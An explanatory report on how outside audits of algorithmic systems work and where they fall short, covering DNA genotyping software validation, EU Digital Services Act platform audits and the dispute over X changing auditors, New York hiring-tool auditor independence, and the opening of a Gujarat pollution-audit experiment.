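New York's rule gives auditors an exact formula. A US forensic science standard from 2020, ASB 018, is worded much more loosely, and audits in that field have also left out important questions. The standard sets out how laboratories should test probabilistic genotyping software before using it in criminal cases. This software compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA and produces a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits the theory that the suspect's DNA is in the sample than the theory that it is not.

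Jin and colleagues examined five of these tests, all of the program STRmix, from four laboratories. They concluded that all five could be read as complying with the standard. But none of the laboratories used the errors they found to set limits on the kinds of DNA sample the software can handle reliably, though establishing those limits is one of the standard's main aims. The laboratories tested mixtures of several people's DNA for false matches and missed matches, but tested accuracy only on samples from one person, which are among the easiest. The standard also names simple two-person mixtures as suitable for the accuracy test.

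The laboratories also left some of the analysts' work out of their audits. Before running the software, an analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample, and a wrong estimate can distort the result. Two of the five audits used the true number instead, which nobody knows in a real case. Analysts often get it wrong. In a 2021 audit by New York City's laboratory, they underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software missed several true matches in mixtures of this kind.

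The standard's loose wording made this possible. It tells laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, but not to decide in advance how many errors would be too many. Maryland's laboratory found that the software missed up to 16% of true matches in some tests and concluded that it had performed as expected, but the report had not stated what rate the laboratory expected.

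The evidence has limits. Jin and colleagues read the standard in the most permissive way to find out what it would allow, and an official assessor might be stricter. Three of the five audits were older than the standard, and only one claimed to comply with it. About 90 US laboratories use STRmix, so five reports may not be typical. The laboratories were validating software for their own use, which makes these audits less independent than the ones New York requires of employers.

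Jin and colleagues recommend more specific requirements, including a minimum set of tests and a clear statement of who must run them. New York's experience suggests that such requirements would make audits easier to check but could still leave out most of what matters. Jin and colleagues also recommend that people other than the standard's users help write it, such as defence lawyers, who have good reason to ask where the software fails. For hiring software, these would be job applicants and their lawyers.

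A stated limit can change a court's ruling. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal judges excluded results from this kind of software because the DNA samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. A judge cannot make that comparison if the laboratory never states a range.

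## What do auditors of large online platforms examine, and what do they decline to judge?

The auditor of a large online platform in Europe has to decide whether the company handled complaints in a "timely" manner, or whether its measures against risks to society are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The Digital Services Act sets no numerical thresholds for these terms, whereas New York City gives auditors of hiring tools a formula to apply. In the first European audits, auditors mostly let the companies define the terms, and they reached no conclusion on some of the most disputed duties.

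### How an Article 37 audit works

Some of the audited duties are simple, such as giving users a way to contact the company. Many concern moderation. For instance, the company must tell users why it removed their posts and let them complain. The hardest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, are to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children.

*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of the 19 reports from the first cycle, lists roughly 60 to 90 applicable duties for each platform, but only 32 for Bing and 34 for Google Search. ChatGPT will presumably have fewer duties too, because the Commission designated it as a search engine (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

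The European Commission's regulation sets out the steps of an audit. The example below applies them to the duty to decide users' complaints about moderation in a timely manner. The 72-hour limit is Facebook's own, which Holznagel found in Facebook's first audit report (*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*). The other numbers are invented.

1. The company and the auditor sign a contract that lists every duty the audit will cover. They attach it to the report.

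2. Before the work starts, the company hands over a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Here the benchmark is a decision within 72 hours.

3. The auditor estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. The duty may be hard to meet, the company's controls may miss failures, and the auditor may miss them as well.

4. The auditor sets the audit criteria, the standards against which it will judge compliance, and a materiality threshold, which is the amount of failure it will tolerate. It adopts the 72-hour limit and decides to accept up to 5% of late decisions.

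5. The auditor gathers evidence. For every duty it must test the company's controls and analyse information about compliance. It has to test compliance directly only where it has reasonable doubts or thinks a test necessary. It may use samples, but the company may not interfere in choosing them. It draws 200 complaints and finds that 24 took longer than 72 hours.

6. The auditor reaches a conclusion. Twelve per cent is above the threshold, so the conclusion is negative. With only four late decisions it would have been positive. If the auditor also thought 72 hours too slow, it would have been positive with comments.

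The auditor repeats this for each duty and then gives its overall opinion.

### Why nearly every platform gets a negative overall opinion

Auditors' conclusions on individual duties are mostly positive. In 2024, the first audit cycle, 72% were positive, 17% were positive with comments and 11% were negative, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Yet 16 of the 19 overall opinions that year (84%) were negative, as were 19 of 23 in 2025.

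Gjorgjiev and colleagues found at least one negative conclusion in 18 of the 19 reports for 2024, all except Wikipedia's. That is slightly more than the number of reports with a negative overall opinion. The two figures should match, since one negative conclusion is enough for a negative overall opinion, but some auditors may have given no overall opinion, as happened with Facebook and Instagram in 2025.

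The rule makes a negative overall opinion very likely. Suppose a platform has 70 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of passing them all is 0.94⁷⁰, or about 1%. Even with a 1% chance of failing each duty, it would get a negative overall opinion about half the time. Real failures tend to cluster at particular companies, which is one reason a few services avoid a negative opinion.

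The overall opinion therefore carries little information. A platform that sends some confirmation emails late can get the same opinion as one that has ignored a serious danger to children. A reader has to read the separate conclusions to tell them apart.

Auditors have not applied the rule consistently either. In 2025, X, which had changed auditors since the first cycle, received no negative conclusion on any duty. Its auditor still gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason. KPMG also had to infer the overall opinions on Snapchat, Stripchat and Pornhub because the reports did not state them.

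### Has compliance improved?

Between the two cycles, the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG calls this a steady improvement. But KPMG is also an auditor in this regime, and its first-cycle clients included TikTok, AliExpress and Amazon's store, so it is not a disinterested judge of whether the audits are working. The reports are public, however, and anyone willing to read them can repeat the count.

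The larger problem is that the percentages exclude the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, since the three figures add up to 100% in each year. Suppose an auditor examines 100 duties and reaches 70 positive conclusions, 15 positive with comments and 15 negative. A year later the company has changed nothing, but the auditor declines to judge ten of the 15 failures because the Commission is investigating them. The positive share rises from 70% to 78%, and the negative share falls from 15% to 6%.

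Four services also joined in 2025, including the pornographic site Stripchat, which had no negative conclusions or comments. Wikipedia went from passing every duty in 2024 to having the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025. Its conduct is unlikely to have got that much worse in a year. The change may be partly due to how the results were recorded and counted. Wikipedia's 2025 auditor gave one conclusion per article of the Act, and KPMG applied each one to every duty in that article.

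However, the detailed results don't fit the idea that auditors became more lenient across the board. Negative conclusions on the rules about recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see, fell to zero from between 13% and 25%. But they rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content and how to challenge the decision, and from zero to 23% on the duty to prioritise reports from officially recognised "trusted flaggers". Auditors also recorded specific fixes that companies had made partway through the year, such as new contact points and support for more languages.

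Some improvement in straightforward duties is therefore likely. Measuring how much of the seven-point rise was real would require applying the same criteria to the same companies in both years.

### Who decides what the law means?

Holznagel, a German lawyer, read most of the first reports and made five criticisms. Auditors did not assess duties that the Commission was investigating, avoided interpreting the law, did little testing, checked how companies had assessed systemic risks but not whether those assessments were right, and gave no assurance about how algorithms work. Avoiding interpretation affects the other four, because an auditor can only find what qualifies as a failure under its criteria.

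Ernst & Young (EY) audited nine of the 19 services in the first cycle. In its report on Facebook, EY usually copied its criteria from the text of the Act, adding "management's definition" of an unclear term where Facebook had one. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, excluded opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no place where EY interpreted the Act for itself or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

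If an audit checks only whether a required option exists, an option that keeps switching itself off will pass. Article 38 requires large platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that the setting did not stay on in Facebook and Instagram, but EY did not raise this in its reports.

Holznagel argues that auditors have to interpret the Act, because under Article 37 they must assess compliance with it, and they can't do that without deciding what it requires. Auditors would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but he thinks their disagreements would help regulators and companies work out what the Act's vague terms should mean.

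The Commission's regulation gives EY a better defence than Holznagel allows. The audit criteria must be "defined on the basis of" information from the company, including its benchmarks. In the preamble, the Commission explains that if a company meets its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks about that benchmark, the conclusion should be positive with comments. An auditor who took this literally would pass a company with a very lenient benchmark and suggest a stricter one. Holznagel answers that the passage can only be about compatible ways of measuring, since otherwise auditors would be checking compliance with the company's version of the law. He is probably right, because the Act outranks the regulation, but the Commission's wording contributed to the confusion.

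Zornetta recounts that when the Commission consulted on the regulation, the large audit firms objected to the lack of common criteria. They warned that results would be hard to compare and that auditors' independence could suffer, but the Commission wanted to leave room for good practice to develop.

Some auditors set their own standards. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first cycle, had to judge whether the platform's terms were in clear and plain language. It ran readability tests on them and disclosed the benchmark it used.

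### How much do auditors test?

Most auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts. Its methods come from financial auditing: inspecting documents, watching staff carry out a procedure, questioning managers, asking third parties for confirmation, and repeating a procedure to see if it works. Zornetta found that auditors looked at samples and outcomes more often than they relied on a company's controls. But the samples were largely the company's own records. Few auditors seem to have tested the service at any scale as a user would.

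EY, for example, described inspecting "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content. Holznagel contrasts this with work under an earlier German social media law, in which testers sent platforms many reports and recorded what happened.

Differences between audits are easiest to see on a narrow duty, such as the Article 26(2) requirement that platforms let users declare that a post is commercial. This matters mostly for influencers paid to promote products. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked this at eight social media platforms. All eight passed, four of them with comments. The only procedure all eight audits shared was asking the responsible managers or staff how the system worked. In five audits, auditors checked whether the label was visible to other users, and in two they checked whether it had been translated into EU languages.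 Deloitte's sample for LinkedIn was one video, and EY did not give a sample size in any of its five audits.

EY's audit report on Pinterest described the labels that advertisers use but did not mention the "paid partnership" label that Pinterest offers to influencers. Annabell could not tell whether EY had overlooked it or considered it out of scope.

The eight passes may be correct, because the Act requires only that the function exists and that other users can clearly identify the posts, and a platform can meet those requirements without doing it well. X passed even though it had no labelling tool and expected users to add a hashtag such as #ad. Annabell's earlier research had found the tools on several of these platforms hard to reach and the labels hard to see, but neither the Act nor any of the auditors had defined how visible a label must be.

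*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines duties that depend more on algorithms. Two of the researchers read the first-cycle audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in all, and recorded how the auditors had checked compliance with three rules.

| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the service recommends posts | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not confirm that the settings had worked throughout the period |
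| No advertising to minors based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate | Accepted the age that users had stated | Reached no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors |
| No targeting of advertisements by sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that a contract made the advertiser's side responsible for the data | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

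None of the checks on advertising would catch targeting that uses a substitute for a prohibited category. An advertiser who can't select people with diabetes may be able to select people who read about sugar-free recipes and glucose monitors. And if Facebook relies on stated age, the audit would count a 13-year-old who claims to be 30 as an adult.

The conclusions were also uneven. TikTok got negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it could not verify something, while YouTube and Meta's platforms got positive ones on evidence that Solarova and colleagues considered no stronger. This could discourage auditors from disclosing doubts, since a company might prefer an auditor that does not disclose them.

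The study covers only the public versions of four reports. The confidential versions may describe better tests, and the researchers could not check whether the auditors had done what they reported. The researchers also favour their own method, in which software imitates users and records how the platform responds. An auditor could, for instance, create pairs of accounts that differ only in age and compare the advertisements they receive. The European Commission already suggests tests of this general kind, including simulated environments, automated data collection and deliberate attempts to defeat a system.

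### Risk assessments and algorithms

Testing matters most for systemic risks, which the company has already assessed itself. An auditor can check whether the company followed a sensible process or whether it reached the right answer. If a video platform rates the risk that it recommends eating-disorder videos to teenagers as "low", an auditor reviewing the process would confirm that somebody scored the risk, gave reasons and got approval. To check the rating itself, the auditor would look at what the platform recommends to teenagers.

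As far as Holznagel could tell, EY's audit of YouTube was mostly procedural. EY inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and the reasons for each score, but nothing in its report suggested that it had estimated any risk itself. The regulation also requires auditors to analyse whether the company assessed its risks diligently and whether its countermeasures are effective, though Holznagel concedes that most of the detailed instructions concern procedure.

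The second audit cycle looks similar to the first. On the main duty to assess systemic risks, 32% of the 2025 conclusions were positive, 45% were positive with comments, and 5% were negative. In the other 18%, the auditor could not reach a verdict. KPMG reports that auditors' remarks were mostly about documentation, especially of how companies had assessed new products.

Auditors have been most reluctant to vouch for the algorithms themselves. EY wrote in its YouTube report that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. It therefore gave no opinion "nor any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. Holznagel calls this a white flag, arguing that possible flaws in an algorithm are a reason to examine it.

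EY did examine some code, to check that the main factors YouTube says it uses to recommend videos matched those in its software. That is a reasonable way to audit the duty to disclose them. The disclaimer can be read as a warning against treating a conclusion on one duty as a general endorsement of the algorithm. That reading works for disclosure but not for Articles 34 and 35, under which the company must assess the harm that its recommendations may cause. An auditor can hardly judge that assessment while taking no view of how the recommender operates.

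Negative conclusions on recommender systems fell to zero in 2025. Those conclusions were about whether platforms explained their systems and offered a version without profiling, so the fall does not show that the recommendations were safe.

### Duties under investigation

An auditor who reaches no conclusion on a duty issues a disclaimer of opinion. In Facebook's first audit report, the auditor did this for 14 of the 66 duties that applied, including the duties to protect minors and to assess systemic risks, and several on moderation. TikTok's first report has six such disclaimers, and AliExpress's has 19. In each case the Commission was investigating the company.

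EY's explanation was that the Commission might hold, or later find, important evidence that Facebook had broken the rules, so EY could not be sure its own evidence was sufficient. This follows the logic of ISAE 3000, under which an auditor who can't get enough suitable evidence must qualify its conclusion, disclaim one or withdraw. The Act makes it harder to have enough evidence because it requires "reasonable assurance", which means stating positively that the company complied. Under the weaker "limited assurance", auditors would state only that they had found no sign of a serious error. Zornetta notes that some participants in the Commission's consultation had asked for the weaker standard.

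Liability is another likely reason, though EY did not mention it in the explanation that Holznagel quotes. If an auditor clears a platform and the Commission then finds a violation, the auditor's reputation will suffer, and someone who relied on the opinion might sue. In a similar disagreement, FTI found that X complied with the duty to give researchers access to public data, although the Commission had reached the opposite view in its preliminary findings.

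Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 lets an auditor skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. If the findings are sensitive, the company can remove them from the public version. Lack of cooperation would be a better excuse, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. He also does not think a company's right not to incriminate itself would excuse the auditors, since companies have only a weak form of that right and the auditors never invoked it.

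The regulation allows for cases in which an auditor can't reach a conclusion, provided the auditor explains why, so the disclaimers aren't plainly unlawful. But an investigation doesn't remove the auditor's access to any records. Under the regulation, outside warning signs are also grounds for "reasonable doubts", which oblige the auditor to gather more evidence. The opening of an investigation isn't among the listed signs, but the list is not exhaustive, and a formal investigation is a stronger warning than most. Holznagel's argument is therefore stronger on this point.

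FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor can assess duties that the Commission is already investigating. FTI audited X's duties on systemic risks while the Commission was investigating how X handled those risks, and reported that it had seen no evidence that X's risk assessments were "robust and effective".

The Commission has stronger powers than any auditor, but its investigations are slow. Many of those still open in early 2026 had begun in the first half of 2024, according to Gjorgjiev and colleagues. If auditors wait for the Commission to finish each time, the public may go years without an audit of the duties that the Commission had most reason to suspect a company of breaking.

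### What the audits found

Auditors did better where they had figures to check. Platforms must publish transparency reports with figures on their moderation, such as how many posts they removed and how often their automated systems made mistakes. Companies had published such figures voluntarily for years, but outsiders could not verify them. Zornetta found that 12 of the 19 services fully passed the first audit of the basic reporting duty.

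When Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to its internal data, it got different numbers from those Zalando had published. Booking.com had misreported how many government orders it had received about illegal or unsafe products. X had left out the error rates of its automated moderation. At LinkedIn, Deloitte could not reach a conclusion because the company had no documented list of the systems that produced its figures.

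Zornetta sorts these results into categories that differ from the legal ones. Her table lists Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat as "partly compliant" and Booking.com, X and Zalando as "not compliant". KPMG reports that roughly 31% of conclusions on this duty in 2024 were negative. That is six of 19, the size of the two groups combined, so KPMG probably counted both as negative. The difference in categories may explain why some platforms with no "not compliant" results in her study still had negative overall opinions.

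Even these checks had gaps. Platforms must send their reasons for individual moderation decisions to a public EU database, but few auditors systematically compared the database with the transparency reports. Wikipedia's auditor found that it complied with a duty to use official reporting templates, even though the templates were not yet in force.

The reports also made public some of the rules that companies had written for themselves, such as Facebook's 72-hour limit for complaints. Another rule concerns users who "frequently" post clearly illegal material, whom the Act requires platforms to suspend. Holznagel learned from the audit that Facebook's threshold was seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the user's access in the relevant region for 24 hours. He considers this surprisingly generous to offenders. Facebook had not defined how quickly it must handle reports from trusted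 flaggers. EY did not challenge these rules, but publishing them gave regulators and critics specific rules to dispute.

In 2025 auditors criticised some platforms for requiring people to log in before they could report illegal content. KPMG found that one platform received a negative conclusion for manipulative design because of its endless scrolling and time-limited offers.

### The 2026 reports

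Companies began publishing the third set of reports in November 2026, and some documents were still missing when Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed them on 1 December in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. It is too early to count the audit opinions and compare the total with KPMG's. The audits were due to cover more than before, including the EU's code of conduct on disinformation for platforms that have signed it.

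Auditors also have firmer criteria for one of the vaguest duties, protecting minors. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines under which it is not enough for users to state their own age. The guidelines aren't binding, but Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now assess their child-protection measures against them.

Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that such checks would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors. FTI had given it the same rating in 2025, before the guidelines became the usual benchmark, so FTI had not needed the guidelines in order to disagree with its client.

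## How independent are the auditors of algorithms?

New York City and the EU both require outside auditors, but they normally let the company (or, in New York, its software vendor) choose and pay them. A company can influence such an auditor in three ways. It can hire a firm it expects to be lenient and drop one that turns out to be strict. It can buy other services from the auditor, which then has more income to lose by upsetting its client. And it can control what data the auditor sees and how the contract defines the job, so that even a scrupulous auditor finds little.

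Each threat to an auditor's independence needs its own remedy. Banning auditors from selling advice to the employers they audit would not stop an employer from handing over only its most flattering data, and full access to the data would not help much if the auditor feared losing next year's contract.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose a scale for the first threat, based on who controls the auditor. The lowest step is self-review, followed by a second team with the same boss, then a separate organisation that the audited company pays. The top step is an auditor that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. They put most third-party algorithmic audits one step below the top, and neither law requires anything higher. The scale ranks auditors' incentives, so an auditor on a low step may still be honest.

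### What the two laws forbid and leave open

| | New York City (Local Law 144) | EU (Article 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays | The employer or the software vendor | The platform |
| Disqualifying ties | Helping to develop, distribute or use the tool; a job with or financial interest in the employer or vendor | Any conflict of interest with the platform |
| Other services | No express limit, apart from work on the tool | None related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after the audit |
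| Fees that depend on the result | No express ban | Banned |
| Longest term | No limit | Ten consecutive years |
| Qualifications | None | Proven expertise, but no licence |

The European rules are formally stricter, but they do almost nothing about the first threat. A platform can replace its auditor every year without giving a reason. The ten-year limit cannot force any auditor out before 2034, because the first audits took place in 2024.

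The European limit on other services applies only to work related to the audit. BDO declares in *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) that it also sells X other "permissible professional services", and that it has sold X no prohibited ones. Readers mostly have to rely on the auditor's own statements about this. KPMG (2025) found that the first audit reports generally attached documents attesting to the auditor's independence and expertise, but these usually come from the auditor. FTI Consulting declares in *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) that it used only staff who had not worked on any matter for X in the previous 12 months. The legal restriction covers the whole firm, although FTI also reported checking for wider conflicts of interest.

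The largest gap in New York City's rule is its treatment of auditors who have advised the vendor. A consultancy that tells a software vendor in March how to raise a low impact ratio, then audits the same tool in June, would be checking its own work. The rule disqualifies the consultancy if its advice amounted to helping develop the tool, but does not define where advice ends and development begins.

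Neither law gives the auditor full control over the terms of the job. According to BDO, X was responsible for deciding which duties applied to it, interpreting them and developing benchmarks. Google (2025) likewise included a list of "management's determinations" on each part of the Act in the audit report for its app store, Google Play. Under the Commission's regulation, auditors must also base their criteria on information from the company, so the rules themselves give the company some influence over the terms.

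The public cannot always see what the auditor and the company agreed. FTI's published report included a statement of work, with sections on access to data and disputes. BDO's contract with X is confidential in the public version of its report. BDO also accepts no responsibility "to anyone other than X" for its work, unless it agrees otherwise in writing. Accounting firms often limit their liability in this way, but the clause does not fit well with an audit meant to serve regulators and the public.

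### How X replaced its auditor

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks. FTI Consulting, a business advisory firm, audited the platform between March and August 2024. Unlike most auditors in the same position, FTI judged duties that the Commission was already investigating, and it gave negative conclusions on two of the main systemic-risk duties.

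FTI found that X needed to assess each of its recommender systems for risks. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had counted this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI wanted it to consider whether leaving the posts up also created risks. X measured whether its safeguards worked mainly by how much prohibited material its systems had missed and users had reported. FTI considered this measure inadequate.

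FTI also reported that it had gathered less evidence in some areas because X regarded information as commercially or legally privileged. Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* that X told FTI it had done a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never produced it.

In its *Audit Implementation Report* (September 2024), X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on the two systemic-risk duties because the Commission's eventual decision might conflict with them. Where it had to describe any alternative measures, X wrote "Not applicable".

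Albert writes that X "simply ignored" FTI's recommendations. That is a fair description of how X responded on systemic risks, but X acted on other parts of the audit. For example, it repaired its contact pages in seven languages and agreed to publish the accuracy of its moderation for each EU language, although it maintained that it was already complying with the law.

X then hired BDO, which agreed the terms of its audit in March 2025. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group had advised auditors that they should often withhold conclusions on duties under investigation. BDO did so for all ten such duties at X. FTI had reached a conclusion on nine of them the year before:

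| Duty under investigation | FTI's conclusion in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Assessing systemic risks | Positive with comments |
| Considering how X's own systems affect those risks | Negative |
| Reducing the risks | Negative |
| Avoiding manipulative design | Negative |
| Telling people what happened to their reports of illegal content | Positive |
| Handling those reports promptly and fairly | No conclusion |
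| Keeping a public archive of advertisements (three duties) | One positive, two positive with comments |
| Giving researchers access to public data | Positive |

### Did X shop for a milder opinion?

Albert thinks X chose an auditor that it could expect to withhold its opinions, and asks whether the companies have already captured the audit system. The order of events fits that suspicion, and the industry group's advice made BDO's approach predictable. But the change of auditor may have other explanations, such as FTI charging more, falling out with X over access to evidence, or deciding not to continue.

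Other platforms' behaviour also reveals little about how they would treat a critical auditor. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Albert found that only X had received negative conclusions on its systemic-risk duties, so the 17 services that kept their auditors had none to react to. AliExpress had none either, because its first auditor, KPMG, had withheld its conclusions on those duties.

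X may also have complied less than its competitors, in which case FTI's negative conclusions would not prove that FTI was unusually strict. To test this fairly, two firms would have to audit the same platform over the same period. FTI was not strict about everything. It passed X on all three duties concerning the advertising archive, but the Commission fined X in December 2025 partly because of that archive.

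The clearest sign that the change of auditor mattered comes from a duty that the Commission was not investigating. In 2024 FTI gave X a negative conclusion on protecting minors, because X generally accepted whatever age users entered. X declined to introduce stronger checks, arguing that very few of its users were minors and that the technical standard FTI had suggested would involve collecting more personal data than the Act requires. A year later BDO judged the same duty and did not give a negative conclusion. BDO's policy on open investigations cannot explain this difference, though X may have improved its protections in the meantime, and two honest auditors could disagree about such a vague duty.

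X's motive remains unproven, but the law lets a platform reject an auditor's findings and then drop the auditor without having to tell anyone why it did so. If the outgoing auditor had to tell the Commission why it left, regulators would have some evidence about motive the next time this happened.

### What hiring-tool auditors said about their work

New York's audits provide less evidence about auditors being dismissed but more about daily commercial pressure. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners by video between July 2023 and January 2024. They sent 42 invitations to people they found through published audits, their own contacts and other interviewees' recommendations. The participants came from data science firms, law firms, consultancies and companies that sell software for managing AI risks, plus one from a non-profit and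 one from an employment platform. At least two researchers coded each transcript by theme.

The sample lacks some auditors with published reports, who declined to take part, and the big consulting firms that audit European platforms, which were not working under the New York law at the time. Auditors also have little reason to admit softening a result. Interviews like these therefore show the pressures on auditors better than they measure how often auditors give in.

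Auditors often had difficulty getting data. The law places duties on employers, but their software vendors often hold the records, and some vendors were reluctant to share them. One auditor described the vendor as the "only adversarial" party in its work. Others said confidentiality agreements between employers and vendors kept them from getting the data they needed. Some clients shared little at first and gave full access only after early results showed a problem.

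Auditors who did get the data had a lot of freedom in how they used it. One told Groves and colleagues that the city gave almost no guidance on sampling, and that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick records that would "give stellar results", but denied doing this. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city forbids this. One client had no data on sex, and assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women because that is roughly the split in the US population.

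The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some thought an auditor should give a score or grade but no advice on improving it. Two of them refused to call themselves auditors because their business was preparing clients for audits. Others saw no conflict between auditing a company and advising it. Two interviewees pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on corporate accounting, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

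Interviewees said that a few employers had done early audits of their own tools, reasoning that another department counted as independent. The city's final rule disqualifies an employer's own employees as auditors, so these audits appear to have broken it.

Auditors commonly sold advice too. Groves and colleagues list 11 of the 17 participants as audit providers, and at least five of those also sold additional services. Two who helped clients prepare for audits said this work paid better than the audit itself, which might be done once or every year. This is the usual form of the second threat, because an auditor that hopes to sell a client a larger contract has a reason to keep the client happy, even if nobody asks it to change a number.

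Clients' wishes also affected what auditors examined. Nine interviewees described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients, although the New York law sets no pass mark. One participant said that job applicants and businesses had very different needs, and that the firm was not responsible for satisfying both. That attitude is ordinary for a business, but applicants do not pay for these audits and no one else in the process represents them.

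### A few firms do most of the audits

In Europe, three of the Big Four accounting networks, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 platform audits. The New York market has different firms but is also concentrated. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, but three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced about 56% of the 44 published reports. For almost all of the 13 reports that had a successor in 2024, the same auditor produced both.

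The figures on repeat business might miss employers that fell out with their auditors, because the researchers could find no 2024 successor for the other 12 reports from 2023. The figures would also miss any employer that discarded an unwelcome draft and hired another auditor before publishing anything. Gerchick and colleagues list this practice, known as "opinion shopping", among the problems that future laws need to prevent.

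Concentration does not necessarily make auditors less independent. A global firm can withstand losing one client more easily than a start-up can, but it could lose several at once if it became known for severity. In Europe, the biggest firms also share a policy of disclaiming an opinion on duties that are under investigation. This lets a platform avoid a judgement on the disputed duties by hiring any of these firms, and a platform that wants a judgement may have to look elsewhere.

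The restrictions on other services can narrow the choice further. Suppose a platform hires Deloitte to help write its risk assessment and KPMG to design its complaints system. If it wants one of the three dominant firms to audit all its duties the following month, only EY is left.

### The case for keeping an auditor

An auditor that returns to the same company each year is harder to mislead than one that has to start from scratch. By its second year, it already knows where the platform keeps its records, which managers run each system and what the company promised to fix. One hiring-tool auditor also told Groves and colleagues that working closely with clients improved their data, which made a better audit possible.

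Qualified auditors may also be scarce. The work requires knowledge of statistics, software and law, and few firms have a record of doing it. A strict rotation rule could push companies towards auditors who are independent but don't understand the systems they audit. It is unclear how serious this shortage is, because companies' preference for auditors they know could also explain why few firms are active. Some of the demand is also recent, and more firms may enter the market if the work is steady.

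These are good arguments against changing auditors too often, but they do not justify letting the company decide when to change. In X's case, they favored keeping FTI, which knew what it had asked X to fix and was well placed to check in 2025 whether X had done so. Albert notes that other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically to stop the two sides from growing too close. A fixed term of several years, which neither side could end early without the regulator's consent, would preserve an auditor's experience and protect it from dismissal after a critical report. It would not stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor. To prevent that, somebody else would have to choose the auditor, as researchers and regulators have tried in other industries.

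## Do audits in other industries become more truthful when the company no longer controls the auditor?

The best evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where economists and the pollution regulator took the choice and payment of auditors away from a random half of the plants in a large sample. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the auditors then told the truth far more often, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. But the economists also checked the auditors' work much more closely than before, so the experiment does not show the effect of independence alone.

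### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Starting in 1996, Gujarat required yearly environmental audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

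On paper, the rules for auditors were stricter than those in New York or the EU. Every four-member team needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew its certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, while the EU allows ten for an online platform. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and could close a polluting plant.

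In practice, the audits had little credibility. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them, but lost.

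### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that the researchers found to be subject to these audits. In 2009 the researchers put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. They made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.

2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.

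3. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck but not which readings the colleges would choose.

4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To judge accuracy, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant:

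score = (auditor's reading − recheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of the recheck readings

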